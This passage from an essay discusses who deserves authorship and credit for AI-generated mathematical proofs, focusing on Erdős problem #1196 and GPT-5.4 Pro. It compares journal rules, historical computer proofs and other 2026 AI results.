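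Critics on technology forums objected most to Math Inc., the start-up whose software produced the Lean version of the proof. They pointed out that Lichtman is involved in the company, and they accused Tao of a conflict of interest because it runs a fellowship program with him and has published a conversation with him. One critic wanted an ethics commission to investigate both men and gave the "Book Proof" remark as an example of hype. The critics did not show that either man was paid or owned shares. Still, Scientific American quotes both men on the importance of the proof and identifies them only by their universities, and Castelvecchi mentions Lichtman and Math Inc. in the same article without connecting them.

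These ties are a good reason to discount such praise. Whether the proof is a "Book Proof" or a new way to think about numbers is a matter of judgement, and a person who works with AI companies may be too ready to see a landmark. Some of the praise has support from people with less to gain. Lichtman wrote on X that Bloom, who had publicly contradicted OpenAI in October, had suggested it might be the first Book Proof from AI. Litt, a critic of the hype, found the result "reasonably interesting", which is probably a safer guide to its importance than its authors' remarks.

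The ties do not cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean applies the same rules to every proof, no matter who sells the software that wrote it, and anyone can run the check again. The account of the run does not depend on Barreto's or OpenAI's word either, because the chat is public and Arb obtained similar proofs from the same model.

It is also hard to see the influence of company ties in the formal credit. Company bias should have led the joint paper to give GPT-5.4 Pro too much credit, because one of the paper's authors works for OpenAI and another had announced that he would. Yet the abstract reduces the model's part to a suggestion. The academic habit of writing "we prove" seems to have influenced the abstract's wording more than anyone's employer did.

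## Can a prompter or a model be the author of a proof?

Under the publishing rules in force in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro cannot be an author of a paper, however much of the mathematics came from it, because it cannot take responsibility for the text. Liam Price can be an author if he accepts responsibility for proofs he cannot check. The rules don't cover who deserves credit for finding a proof, and people disagree about that for reasons that go back to the first computer proofs.

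### The rules

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers, and most of them follow its rule that an AI tool cannot be an author. COPE (2023) reasons that a tool cannot take responsibility for the work and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licenses. Authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for the whole manuscript, including anything the tool produced. COPE issued the statement in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, and mentioned writing, images and data as uses of AI, but not the discovery of a proof.

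The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts COPE's position almost word for word. The rules in the London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, fit #1196 better. Authors must declare any use of AI in "generating ideas, performing calculations, constructing or verifying proofs", but an AI tool still cannot be an author, because it cannot be accountable for all aspects of the work.

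The eight authors posted the joint paper on arXiv, a free online repository that moderates papers but does not referee them. Its policy bars AI tools from author lists and requires authors to report significant use of them. Each author takes full responsibility for all of a paper's contents, however they were produced. In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote on X that errors from AI tools are "the responsibility of the author(s)", as 404 Media reported. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

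On 2 June 2026, the International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of mathematical organizations, endorsed a set of recommendations that grew out of a conference in the Netherlands. Its secretary general announced the endorsement in Sorger (2026), *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. A working group of 16 people wrote the recommendations, published as Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The group writes that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". This goes further than COPE, which denies AI tools authorship but does not discuss other kinds of credit. The declaration is not binding, and the joint paper came out a month before it.

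The most explicit test of human authorship comes from medicine. Under the ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must meet four criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
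- final approval of the version to be published
- agreement to be accountable for the work, by making sure that questions about any part of it are investigated and resolved

People who meet only some of these criteria belong in the acknowledgments, with a description of what they did. Anyone who meets the first criterion must get the chance to help draft, review and approve the paper, so that a group cannot deny someone authorship by keeping them from meeting the others. The committee added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under its current rules, authors should not list or cite an AI tool as an author. These rules do not bind mathematicians, but they can be used to compare the candidates for authorship of #1196.

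### Applying the tests

Nobody submitted the model's text of 13 April to a journal, so the question is whether anyone could have signed it as its author. The May paper is a different text with several other theorems. The table applies the four criteria to both texts.

| Text and candidate | Substantial contribution | Drafting or critical review | Final approval | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
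| April proof: Price | Slight | No | Yes, by posting it | Possible only with help |
| April proof: GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| April proof: OpenAI | Built the general tool | No | No | Legally able, but never agreed |
| April proof: Lichtman and Tao | No | No, they read it afterwards | No | No |
| May paper: Price | Arguable | Not public | Presumably | With his co-authors |
| May paper: GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes | In part | No | No |
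| May paper: OpenAI | Built the general tool | No | No | Legally able, but never agreed |
| May paper: Lichtman and Tao | Yes | Yes | Presumably | Yes |

If Price had submitted the April proof under his own name, he would have failed the test of drafting and review, because the model wrote the text and he could not judge it. He also contributed little to the conception. In a clinical trial, the person who thinks of the question and plans how to answer it has done much of the intellectual work. Here, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had asked the question, and the model planned how to answer it.

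Price has a better claim to authorship of the May paper. Acquiring data can count as a substantial contribution, and he acquired the model's proof, which was rather like data for the other authors, who analysed it and built on it. The analogy doesn't settle the question, because ICMJE also gives "collected data" as an example of what an acknowledgment might mention. His authorship then depends on what he did for the manuscript, which nobody has described publicly. He could, for instance, have reviewed the paper's account of the run, which he knew more about than any of his co-authors did.

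Price can meet the accountability requirement more easily under the medical editors' rules than under arXiv's. The medical editors require an author to make sure questions get answered and to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, so Price could pass a question about the zeta function to Tao. On arXiv, he is individually responsible for every theorem in the paper, including those he does not understand. He was free to accept that responsibility, but he had to rely on his co-authors to justify accepting it.

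If obtaining the first proof was a substantial contribution, the other seven authors were right to offer Price authorship. By the same reasoning, the medical rules would have entitled Will Sawin and George Lowther to an invitation for their results on the exact weight. Whether they received one is not public.

GPT-5.4 Pro easily meets the contribution criterion for the April proof, and it also drafted the text. It fails on approval and accountability, the two criteria that the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) singles out as ones a chatbot cannot meet. If asked whether it approves the final version, the model would probably answer yes, but that answer would not commit anyone to anything.

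COPE's legal objection does not apply to OpenAI, which can sign a license, declare a conflict of interest and be sued. The company does not qualify as an author because it built a general tool and contributed nothing specific to this problem. The medical editors allow a group's name on a paper, but only if identifiable people in the group meet all four authorship criteria. Boris Alexeev signed the May paper as an individual, with OpenAI listed only as his affiliation.

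Lichtman and Tao had no part in writing the April text, but they are the clearest authors of the May paper.

### Three older computer proofs

Mathematicians faced similar questions decades before language models. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it with a computer. They found well over a thousand arrangements of regions such that every map had to contain at least one. The computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample.

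Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published their proof of the four color theorem in two parts in 1977, the second with John Koch, a graduate student who had written programs for it. The computer was not an author. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, recall that computer-assisted proofs were controversial at first because nobody could fully check them by hand. Mathematicians came to accept them once authors provided code that others could run and stated clearly which steps relied on it. The controversy was mainly about whether to believe the proof, since people had clearly supplied the strategy.

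Even so, the computer's part was not purely mechanical. Appel and Haken later recalled that their program had begun to combine the tricks they had taught it into strategies cleverer than the ones they would have tried. They still took the credit, which seems fair because they had devised both the plan and the tricks. That reasoning doesn't apply to Price, who taught GPT-5.4 Pro nothing. Koch is a closer precedent, since he was a co-author whose main contribution was not the central idea. However, writing those programs took expertise, whereas Price wrote a few lines of general instructions.

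The Robbins conjecture is much more like #1196. It concerns the equation

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

If + means "or" and n means "not", the equation is true in ordinary logic. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether the equation, together with the rules that the order and grouping of additions do not matter, implies all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, was among those who tried and failed to answer him. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the equation and those rules do imply all the laws, after running for about eight days.

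McCune published the proof in 1997 as its only author and stated in the abstract that EQP had found it automatically. His statement is much plainer than the phrase in the joint paper's abstract, "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro". Being the only listed author evidently did not prevent McCune from telling readers where the proof came from.

Like McCune, Price started a program and waited for the answer, but McCune had also designed his program and chosen its search strategy, and he could explain the result. Steve Winker had helped him by showing that it would be enough to derive a simpler condition, which is what EQP did. For #1196, OpenAI built the system, Price started it, and specialists explained what it had found. The Robbins case is a good precedent for naming a human as the author of a proof that a machine found, but we can't use it to decide who among OpenAI, Price and the specialists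 should take McCune's place.

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has listed his computer as a co-author since the late 1980s, a practice the rules now forbid. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "3B1", after an AT&T computer he used at the time. In 1990 a mathematics journal published a very short proof of Dixon's theorem, an identity about binomial coefficients, with Ekhad as the sole author. Zeilberger credits his computer this way because he thinks computers should get credit for what they do.

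Ekhad shows that a machine can be listed as an author without causing serious problems, but Zeilberger was always accountable. He wrote the programs, and readers knew to ask him about mistakes. A similar arrangement could have worked for GPT-5.4 Pro, with Tao or Lichtman vouching for it. It would also have put the name of a commercial product in every full citation of the paper. That would be very effective advertising, and Alper and colleagues object to companies using mathematics to advertise.

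### Arguments about the prompter

Reporters who named Price as the solver did not argue for it, but there is a reasonable case for doing so. Without him, there would have been no proof on 13 April. He also made the output of a private chat a public claim by posting it. Finally, a tool cannot be an author, so its output should count as the work of the person who used it.

Price's causal role in the proof is too weak to make him its author. Without Bloom's website he might never have seen the problem, and nobody calls Bloom the author. The reruns suggest that others could have obtained a similar result, and Klowden and Tao note that software can now largely automate even the writing of the first prompt. If someone had written a script to send every problem on Bloom's site to the model, it would be odd to call that person the author of each resulting proof.

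A defender of Price could answer that priority has always gone to the person who did something first, even when others would soon have done it too. That is a good reply to the objection based on the reruns, but it supports calling him the first person to obtain a proof of #1196, which is different from having devised it.

Price also deserves credit for posting the answer. Mathematicians can't use a proof that sits in an unread chat, and he risked public embarrassment if it was wrong or already known, as he and Barreto had found with #333. But this is the credit due to someone who makes a discovery public.

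Publishing rules give some support to the claim that a tool's output counts as its user's work, since COPE holds authors responsible for whatever their AI tools produce. But a person can be responsible for a text without having thought of its contents, as a newspaper editor is for articles that other people wrote. Klowden and Tao make a similar distinction in an essay from March 2026, a few weeks before the run. They ask who is responsible for an AI's errors and who gets credit for its insights, and add that these "may not be the same party". Price accepted responsibility for the April text by posting it, but the insight in it was not his.

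The case against Price as author assumes that the author of a proof must have contributed some of its mathematics. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe his situation, though they do not discuss him. With the best AI systems, they write, an answer "may arrive without the user undertaking the intellectual labor of producing it". They argue that mathematicians, who used to treat a paper as evidence that its author had engaged with the subject, can no longer do so when an AI wrote the proof, even if a person has checked it.

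In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) proposes a practical test. Results should not appear in print unless their authors can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on them, with correct attribution. Price could not have passed this test in April, but the May paper's eight authors could pass it together. Tao refers to "the authors" as a group, presumably on purpose, because applying the test to each author separately would probably rule out his own paper with Price.

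Requiring every co-author to contribute mathematics would also be stricter than mathematical custom. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, one of the most productive partnerships in mathematics, agreed that it did not matter if one of them had contributed nothing to a paper they both signed. Harald Bohr reported that this was meant to prevent quarrels. But Hardy and Littlewood could each understand what the other wrote, so their rule does not settle whether someone like Price should sign.

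Alper and colleagues offer some support for including him. They want mathematicians to welcome people from outside the field and to create "pathways for meaningful participation". They also expect newcomers to respect the field's values, including the principle that authors take credit for their discovery and responsibility for its correctness. Listing him as one of eight authors, with a disclosure of how the run worked, is a reasonable compromise between these aims, but naming him as sole author of the April proof would have been misleading.

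### Arguments about the model

Bloom's entry on #1196 is the most direct statement that the model deserves to be named, and Zeilberger has defended the general principle for decades. Levent Alpöge followed that principle in November 2026 when, as Hadari and Koberda report, he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The argument for naming a model is that credit should go to whoever or whatever produced the decisive idea. For #1196, that idea was to use von Mangoldt weights in a random chain, and it came from GPT-5.4 Pro.

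Alper and colleagues reject the principle. They argue that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor" behind a result, and that models trained on published work often fail to cite the work they draw on. A Scientific American article on the declaration also reports that language models regurgitate human ideas, often without attribution.

This objection has some force for #1196, because the proof relied on ideas from Erdős, Lubell and Mertens, among others. The joint paper credits all three. But specialists found no earlier work that combined these ideas in the same way, so giving the model's share of the credit to "human labor" in general would not give it to anyone known to have thought of combining them like this.

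In their declaration, Alper and colleagues want authors who cannot satisfactorily trace an idea to say so in the paper. Naming GPT-5.4 Pro as the source largely meets this request, because readers then know that the idea came from a system whose sources nobody can fully reconstruct. On this view, the model's name identifies where the proof came from and need not be a reward.

The use of AI in a proof matters even when the proof is correct. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. Readers would draw different conclusions about the people who signed them. They cite Daniel Litt's point that institutions have long used mathematical writing as a sign of both progress and expertise, and now have to separate the two. If the joint paper had not mentioned the model, a hiring committee might have credited its authors with an idea none of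 them had.

The argument against making the model an author is that an author must be able to answer for errors and a model cannot. The second premise is hard to dispute. GPT-5.4 Pro cannot notice a complaint about the paper and send in a correction on its own initiative, and a one-year ban from arXiv would not affect it. When people later questioned it about its proof, its explanations did not reliably describe what it had done.

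Mathematicians have not always enforced the first premise. In 2015 Steve Butler, Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham published a paper on Egyptian fractions, 19 years after Erdős died. He could not approve the final text or correct mistakes in it, so his co-authors had to. Many people would accept this exception because Erdős had contributed to the work and had spent his life answering for his mathematics. But it shows that a paper can have an author who deserves to be listed even though only the others are accountable for it. Someone who wanted to list a model could ask for the same exception.

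Formal verification in Lean also weakens the premise, at least for #1196. Tao writes that the correctness of a formally verified proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author".

But authors answer for more than correctness. ICMJE says a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Lean cannot check whether someone else had already solved a problem or whether a paper cites the right people. The solution to #333 turned out not to be original, and people had to acknowledge that. The need for someone to answer for such failures is a sound reason to keep models off author lists, but not to describe a model's discovery as someone else's. The declaration's rule against giving AI any credit therefore goes too far. If it applied to Bloom's entry, he would have to replace an accurate account of who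 solved #1196 with a vaguer one.

### The company and other hidden contributors

A case for crediting OpenAI would rest on its staff having built the system that supplied the joint paper's central idea. LaTeX and Lean also helped to produce the paper, but neither supplied that idea. Klowden and Tao include people who build such systems among the "hidden" contributors to AI-assisted research, since engineers decide what goes into a model's training data without ever meeting the researchers who use the model. They ask whether ordinary citation can cope with hundreds or thousands of contributors, and whether naming the model is enough.

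The best reply is that OpenAI sold access to a general product it had made, and nobody there had to know about primitive sets for Price's run to succeed. Astronomers name the telescope they used and often thank the people who run it, but they don't list its manufacturer as an author. Publishers also try to keep AI companies from acquiring rights over papers. The London Mathematical Society requires authors to confirm that the provider of their AI tool does not claim ownership of their content in its terms.

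If OpenAI deserves credit for training the model, the mathematicians whose writing it was trained on deserve credit too. Their claim may be stronger, because some of them worked on the ideas the proof used. Alper and colleagues warn that publicity about AI results tends to undervalue these earlier contributions. They add that developers obtained much of the training data by exploiting licenses not written with AI in mind, or by violating copyright.

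Naming only GPT-5.4 Pro would have been inadequate for #1196 because readers would not have learned about Lubell's argument or Erdős's method. The joint paper names the model, its maker and the earlier mathematicians, which is about as much as citation can do. Neither citations nor an author list could identify everyone whose work influenced the model.

### Credit for explaining the proof

Tao's essay contains the strongest case for crediting people who make a proof understandable. He argues that solving as many problems as possible is an inadequate goal. Solutions must also be correct, and other mathematicians must be able to understand them, accept them and use them in their own work. The important results must then become part of the standard theory that students learn. Now that AI can produce proofs quickly, these later stages are the slow ones. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to put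 less weight on being first and more on explaining, refereeing and organizing results.

A supporter of the declaration quoted by Leiden University (2026) describes the goal of mathematical research as human understanding. If that is the goal, the specialists who explained the raw proof of #1196 supplied much of its value.

Tao goes further, writing that people should regard a proof as "incomplete" if no human can properly explain it, even if software has verified it. By that standard, the model had not quite solved #1196 when Price posted its answer, and the specialists who explained the proof completed the solution. This standard seems too strong, because the argument was already sound on 13 April and the specialists discovered that it was. It is more accurate to credit their explanation as a separate achievement.

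Tao also has a stake in the question, since explaining and generalizing the proof was a large part of his contribution. This does not make his argument wrong, and he was calling for more credit for explanation in general, not for himself. The history of the four-color theorem suggests that this would be a real change of habit. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof that was easier to check, and Georges Gonthier later had a computer verify the theorem in full. Specialists know both results well, but most people still associate the theorem with Appel and Haken.

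The people who explained #1196 already have a good deal of credit, because others will cite their paper. Tao's argument would make more difference to people who get less recognition for similar work. He points out that referees work voluntarily and largely without credit. The people in Bloom's comment thread who tested the proof, simplified it or connected it with older ideas are in a similar position. The joint paper mentions several of them only in a footnote or not at all.

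## How was credit worded for other AI proofs?

On his website, Bloom credits the model with solving #1196 and names the prompter in brackets. He used the same wording for #119 in July 2026, but it appears in none of the other papers or announcements compared here. In those, who was named first usually depended on who made the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic named their models first when their employees had run them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced two results himself and presented the model as his partner.

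| Result (2026) | Who ran the model | Byline | How the model appears | Who explained the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1196, April | Price, an outside amateur | Eight people, for the joint paper | Solver on the website, source of a suggestion in the abstract | Lichtman, Tao and their co-authors |
| Unit distance, May | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | Solver | Nine outside mathematicians |
| #119, July | Korsky | Bloom, for an exposition | Solver, "prompted by Korsky" | Bloom |
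| Jacobian conjecture, July | Alpöge | Alpöge, for a post on X | Tool and "close friend" | Tao |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | A non-mathematician at Anthropic | Claude | Author | Two Anthropic mathematicians |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge | Alpöge, for a four-page note | Partner | Nobody yet |

### An older proof turns up

Price and Barreto's claim about #333 failed within hours because Erdős had published a solution himself. A language model's early 2026 proof of #281 lost only part of its credit.

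Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems on GitHub. He put the proof of #281 in the first section, for AI solutions with no known precedent, and called it perhaps the clearest example so far. He was impressed that the model made no mistakes with limits and quantifiers, as earlier models almost certainly would have. Then someone checked the older references and found that published results already implied the answer. The proof moved to the second section, for AI solutions with a precedent in the literature.

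The model therefore kept credit for a correct proof but lost credit for being first. The correction was sensible, and it was easy because anyone maintaining a list can move an entry. A newspaper can't do much about a headline that people have already read. The proof of #1196 could still lose credit for being first in the same way.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős's unit distance conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The counterexample exceeds the conjectured limit, with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for infinitely many n, where ε is a small positive constant.

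OpenAI announced on 20 May that "an internal OpenAI model has disproved this longstanding conjecture." Three weeks earlier, it had described #1196 as solved "with help from" GPT-5.4 Pro. Both proofs came from a single run, so the difference in wording doesn't reflect how much the models did. OpenAI may have credited its model more directly in May because there was no outside prompter to share the credit with.

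The technical paper lists only OpenAI as its author, so readers can't tell from the byline which person vouches for the argument. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. They did roughly the same jobs as Price and the first experts did for #1196, but Price became a co-author of the joint paper.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the AI's proof. Three of its nine authors, Bloom, Litt and Sawin, also commented on #1196. The paper introduces the theorem as "due to an internal model at OpenAI" and calls its own proof a "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized version" of the AI's. The joint paper on #1196 has no similar statement under its theorem.

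Alon and colleagues also explain in a footnote that by "AI proof" they mean that the internal model generated the mathematics in one shot and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. This is more precise than "autonomous" because it separates finding an argument from making it readable. The nine mathematicians therefore worked from a file that people had already helped revise.

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI solicited the companion paper from experts it chose. Price, by contrast, had to rely on Barreto's contacts and Bloom's comment thread to find readers. Being chosen by OpenAI does not seem to have made the experts flatter the model. Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", though the company gave it full credit for the result.

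Having two papers also makes the proof easier to cite. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), a follow-up to the disproof, cites OpenAI's paper and the nine mathematicians' paper separately. Anyone who builds on #1196 will normally cite only the joint paper, which covers both the discovery and the explanation.

Reporters did not always follow OpenAI's wording. Physics World wrote that Price "fed the problem statement into" GPT-5.4 Pro, but that OpenAI "had used artificial intelligence to disprove" the conjecture. These verbs make OpenAI's role sound more active than Price's, a difference that the facts do not support. The joint paper's verbs also suggest an unsupported difference between Price and Arb Research.

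### Alpöge and the Jacobian conjecture

According to the Jacobian conjecture, any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant (a quantity calculated from the map's derivatives) is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. On 19 July Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions.

Alpöge wrote on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked Akhil Mathew, a University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem, and his "other close friend fable", which had worked on it during the World Cup final. Fable is Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. He jokingly thanked the model in the same way as Mathew, although Mathew had suggested the question and the model had worked on the answer. The wording also makes Alpöge's own contribution hard to judge.

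Adamczewski and Bloom are more careful, attributing the account of the discovery to Alpöge. They write that Alpöge presented the counterexample, "stating that it was discovered using Claude Fable 5". On the page for #1196, Bloom says outright that GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem, perhaps because he could read the chat in that case.

A counterexample like this needs less explanation than a long proof, because anyone with a computer algebra program can check the map. Several mathematicians checked it independently. Tao had published an explanation of it by the end of July, but the disproof did not depend on his explanation.

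### A paper by Claude

The case most like Price's took place inside the company Anthropic, which announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a particular line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, who ran the session, works at Anthropic but is not a mathematician. He asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the full hypothesis. According to a blog post by the AI software company MindStudio, he then mostly sent encouragement and gave little technical direction. He did more than Price, who sent one prompt and waited, but he does not seem to have supplied more of the mathematics.

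Price is one of eight authors on a paper that cannot list GPT-5.4 Pro as an author. Anthropic did almost the opposite, publishing a paper that lists Claude, not Sumner, as the author. The company could do this on its own website, where journal and arXiv rules do not apply. Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the paper and wrote a short note for experts, and Claude also produced a version for a computer to check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* likewise describes the result as "a paper written by" the model.

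Anthropic also released *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an annotated transcript of one sub-agent, a copy of Claude with its own task inside Sumner's larger session. The sub-agent worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes and sent 54 messages. Its instructions were to develop an idea about zeros off the line. It found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not suggested.

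Another copy of Claude had written those instructions. So "prompted by" would apply to Sumner for the whole session and to Claude for the decisive part, which makes Bloom's formula hard to apply. Like Price's chat, the transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning. But it does include the model's 53 uses of software tools, and the editors clearly separate their introduction from the record.

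### A dispute over Navier–Stokes

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations for moving fluids. According to the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had written hours earlier about his progress with Alpöge on related problems and about his dealings with OpenAI. He credited the basic idea of his and Alpöge's program to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and pointed out that no language model had proposed it.

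Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the question of whether OpenAI's models could have used data from the two mathematicians. Its headline calls the result a controversy over who gets credit. No such rival claim arose over #1196. Lichtman had been working on the problem and had discussed it with people at two AI companies, but the model's proof used a different approach from his, and he praised it.

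In a dispute like this, a public chat would show whether somebody had put another person's idea into the prompt, but not whether the idea was in the model's training data. AI companies keep most information about that data private.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) credited AI with proving a weaker form of the hypothesis. It said human experts had explained this proof, "unlike other recent AI proofs".

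The proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's note. Alpöge writes that he believes he has, "working with Claude, discovered a proof". He had Claude work with him to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation in number theory. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". As an example, he says that Claude chose the length of a chain of operations, a number he thinks will astonish other mathematicians.

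In a few sentences, Alpöge says more about who contributed what than the eight authors say about their own shares in the joint paper. But readers can check Price's part in the published chat, while they have only Alpöge's word for his account. Alpöge also had a reason to be generous to Claude, because his employer makes it. But the praise makes his own achievement look smaller, so it is not simply self-serving.

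Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a comparison by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta. Alpöge guided Claude as an expert for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Price's run belongs with the single-prompt results. "Prompted by" describes that kind of work well, but it would leave out most of what Alpöge says he did.

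Other people soon reworded the credit. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who checked the 17 million lines of Lean code refer to "Alpöge's proof" and "congratulate him on this achievement", but do not mention Claude. They were certifying a theorem and had no need to give its history, but they chose to congratulate Alpöge, who by his own account had not done it alone.

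The press was as divided over credit as it had been for #1196. Torres lists a Scientific American headline that credits an "Anthropic mathematician". Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, credits the proof to AI in the headline and to an Anthropic employee with "an AI tool" in the summary. Brumfiel (2026), writing for NPR in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, names nobody in the headline or summary. Mowshowitz names both the employee and Claude, putting Claude first.

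Nobody has yet made this proof readable, as Lichtman and Tao did for #1196. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there is no paper, only the code and the note. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Whoever makes the argument readable will have a strong claim to credit of their own.

### Where "prompted by" works

Both times Bloom used the formula, a person outside the AI companies had brought him a result, and he wanted to name that person without calling them the solver. For #119 he wrote "GPT (prompted by Korsky)", which is less exact than "GPT-5.4 Pro" because OpenAI has released many models called GPT. Bloom also earned some of the credit by writing an exposition of the proof.

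Companies have little reason to use the phrase "prompted by". If OpenAI had written that its model disproved the unit distance conjecture "prompted by Lijie Chen", readers would have wondered what Chen had told the model. Specialists also have reason to avoid the phrase, because they often did more than prompt the model.

In a paper on #960, #987 and several other Erdős problems, the human authors describe their role as simply digesting the models' proofs and improving the write-ups. They also mention one change they made to an argument and one follow-up question they asked. This wording is more informative than "prompted by" or "with AI assistance" and takes only a few lines.

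### Tao's list

Scientific American reported early in 2026 that, according to Tao's list, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since the previous October. Most of that help was literature search, though headlines about famous conjectures give a different impression. Sawhney and Sellke, for instance, had used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to ten problems. Tao's list has separate sections for such finds and for new proofs, which is important because counting them together would be badly misleading.

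Tao also looked for trends in the results, and in early 2026 he saw a trade-off between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or new the solution was. Fully autonomous solutions were at one end. They were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and often a very similar result was already in the literature. Proofs in which AI had modified an existing solution came next. The proof of #1196 does not fit this trade-off, because the run was autonomous and the specialists still thought the central idea was new.

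The first two sections of the list are divided by novelty. To find out whether a person sent one message or corrected the model for weeks, a reader needs the chat or a careful description. Such descriptions will get harder to collect as AI results multiply, because few of them are likely to have eight authors and a long disclosure. A public database of AI results in mathematics, which takes some of its entries from Tao's list, had 14 entries at the end of 2025, 66 at the end of March 2026 and 258 by the middle of that year.

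### What a better record would contain

In a June Science News article, *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) identifies three norms under pressure: checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone. The #1196 proof meets all three fairly well. Lean has checked the theorem, the main records name the model, and Price used a product that anyone could buy. By contrast, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, the public could not use that model.

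In his congress lecture, Tao complained that people often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human guidance, the computing power used and how much of the answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat these complaints and add that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems. They also mention unpublished prompts, a point that applies to the unit distance and Jacobian results but not to Price's chat, which is public.

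Tao endorses the Leiden Declaration's proposal that papers include a section on tools and computational resources. He wants to avoid "at all costs" a situation where authors use AI secretly for fear of criticism. He suggests that journals could automatically flag papers with missing attribution, and he wants new places to publish negative results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that the mathematician Martin Hairer asks authors to trace sources, rewrite the text in their own words and disclose AI use that materially affects the mathematics. It also reports that Tim Gowers questions rules that reserve all credit for humans.

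Put together, these proposals ask for more than #1196 provides:

| Information | What is public for #1196 |
|---|---|
| Human guidance | All of it for the successful run, in the shared chat |
| AI tools used | Named in the paper's disclosure |
| Number of attempts | Known for Arb's ten reruns, but not for Price |
| Computing power | Running time only |
| The model's reasoning | A summary |
| Origin of the ideas | Earlier work cited; the model's own sources unknown |
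| Each author's contribution | Only in part |

Some gaps are easier to fill than others. Only OpenAI could release the full reasoning or the computing cost. Price could say whether he had tried the problem before, and the eight authors could add a paragraph on who did what. They could also archive a copy of the chat, since the best evidence of Price's part is a shared link on OpenAI's website that either the company or the account's owner could remove.
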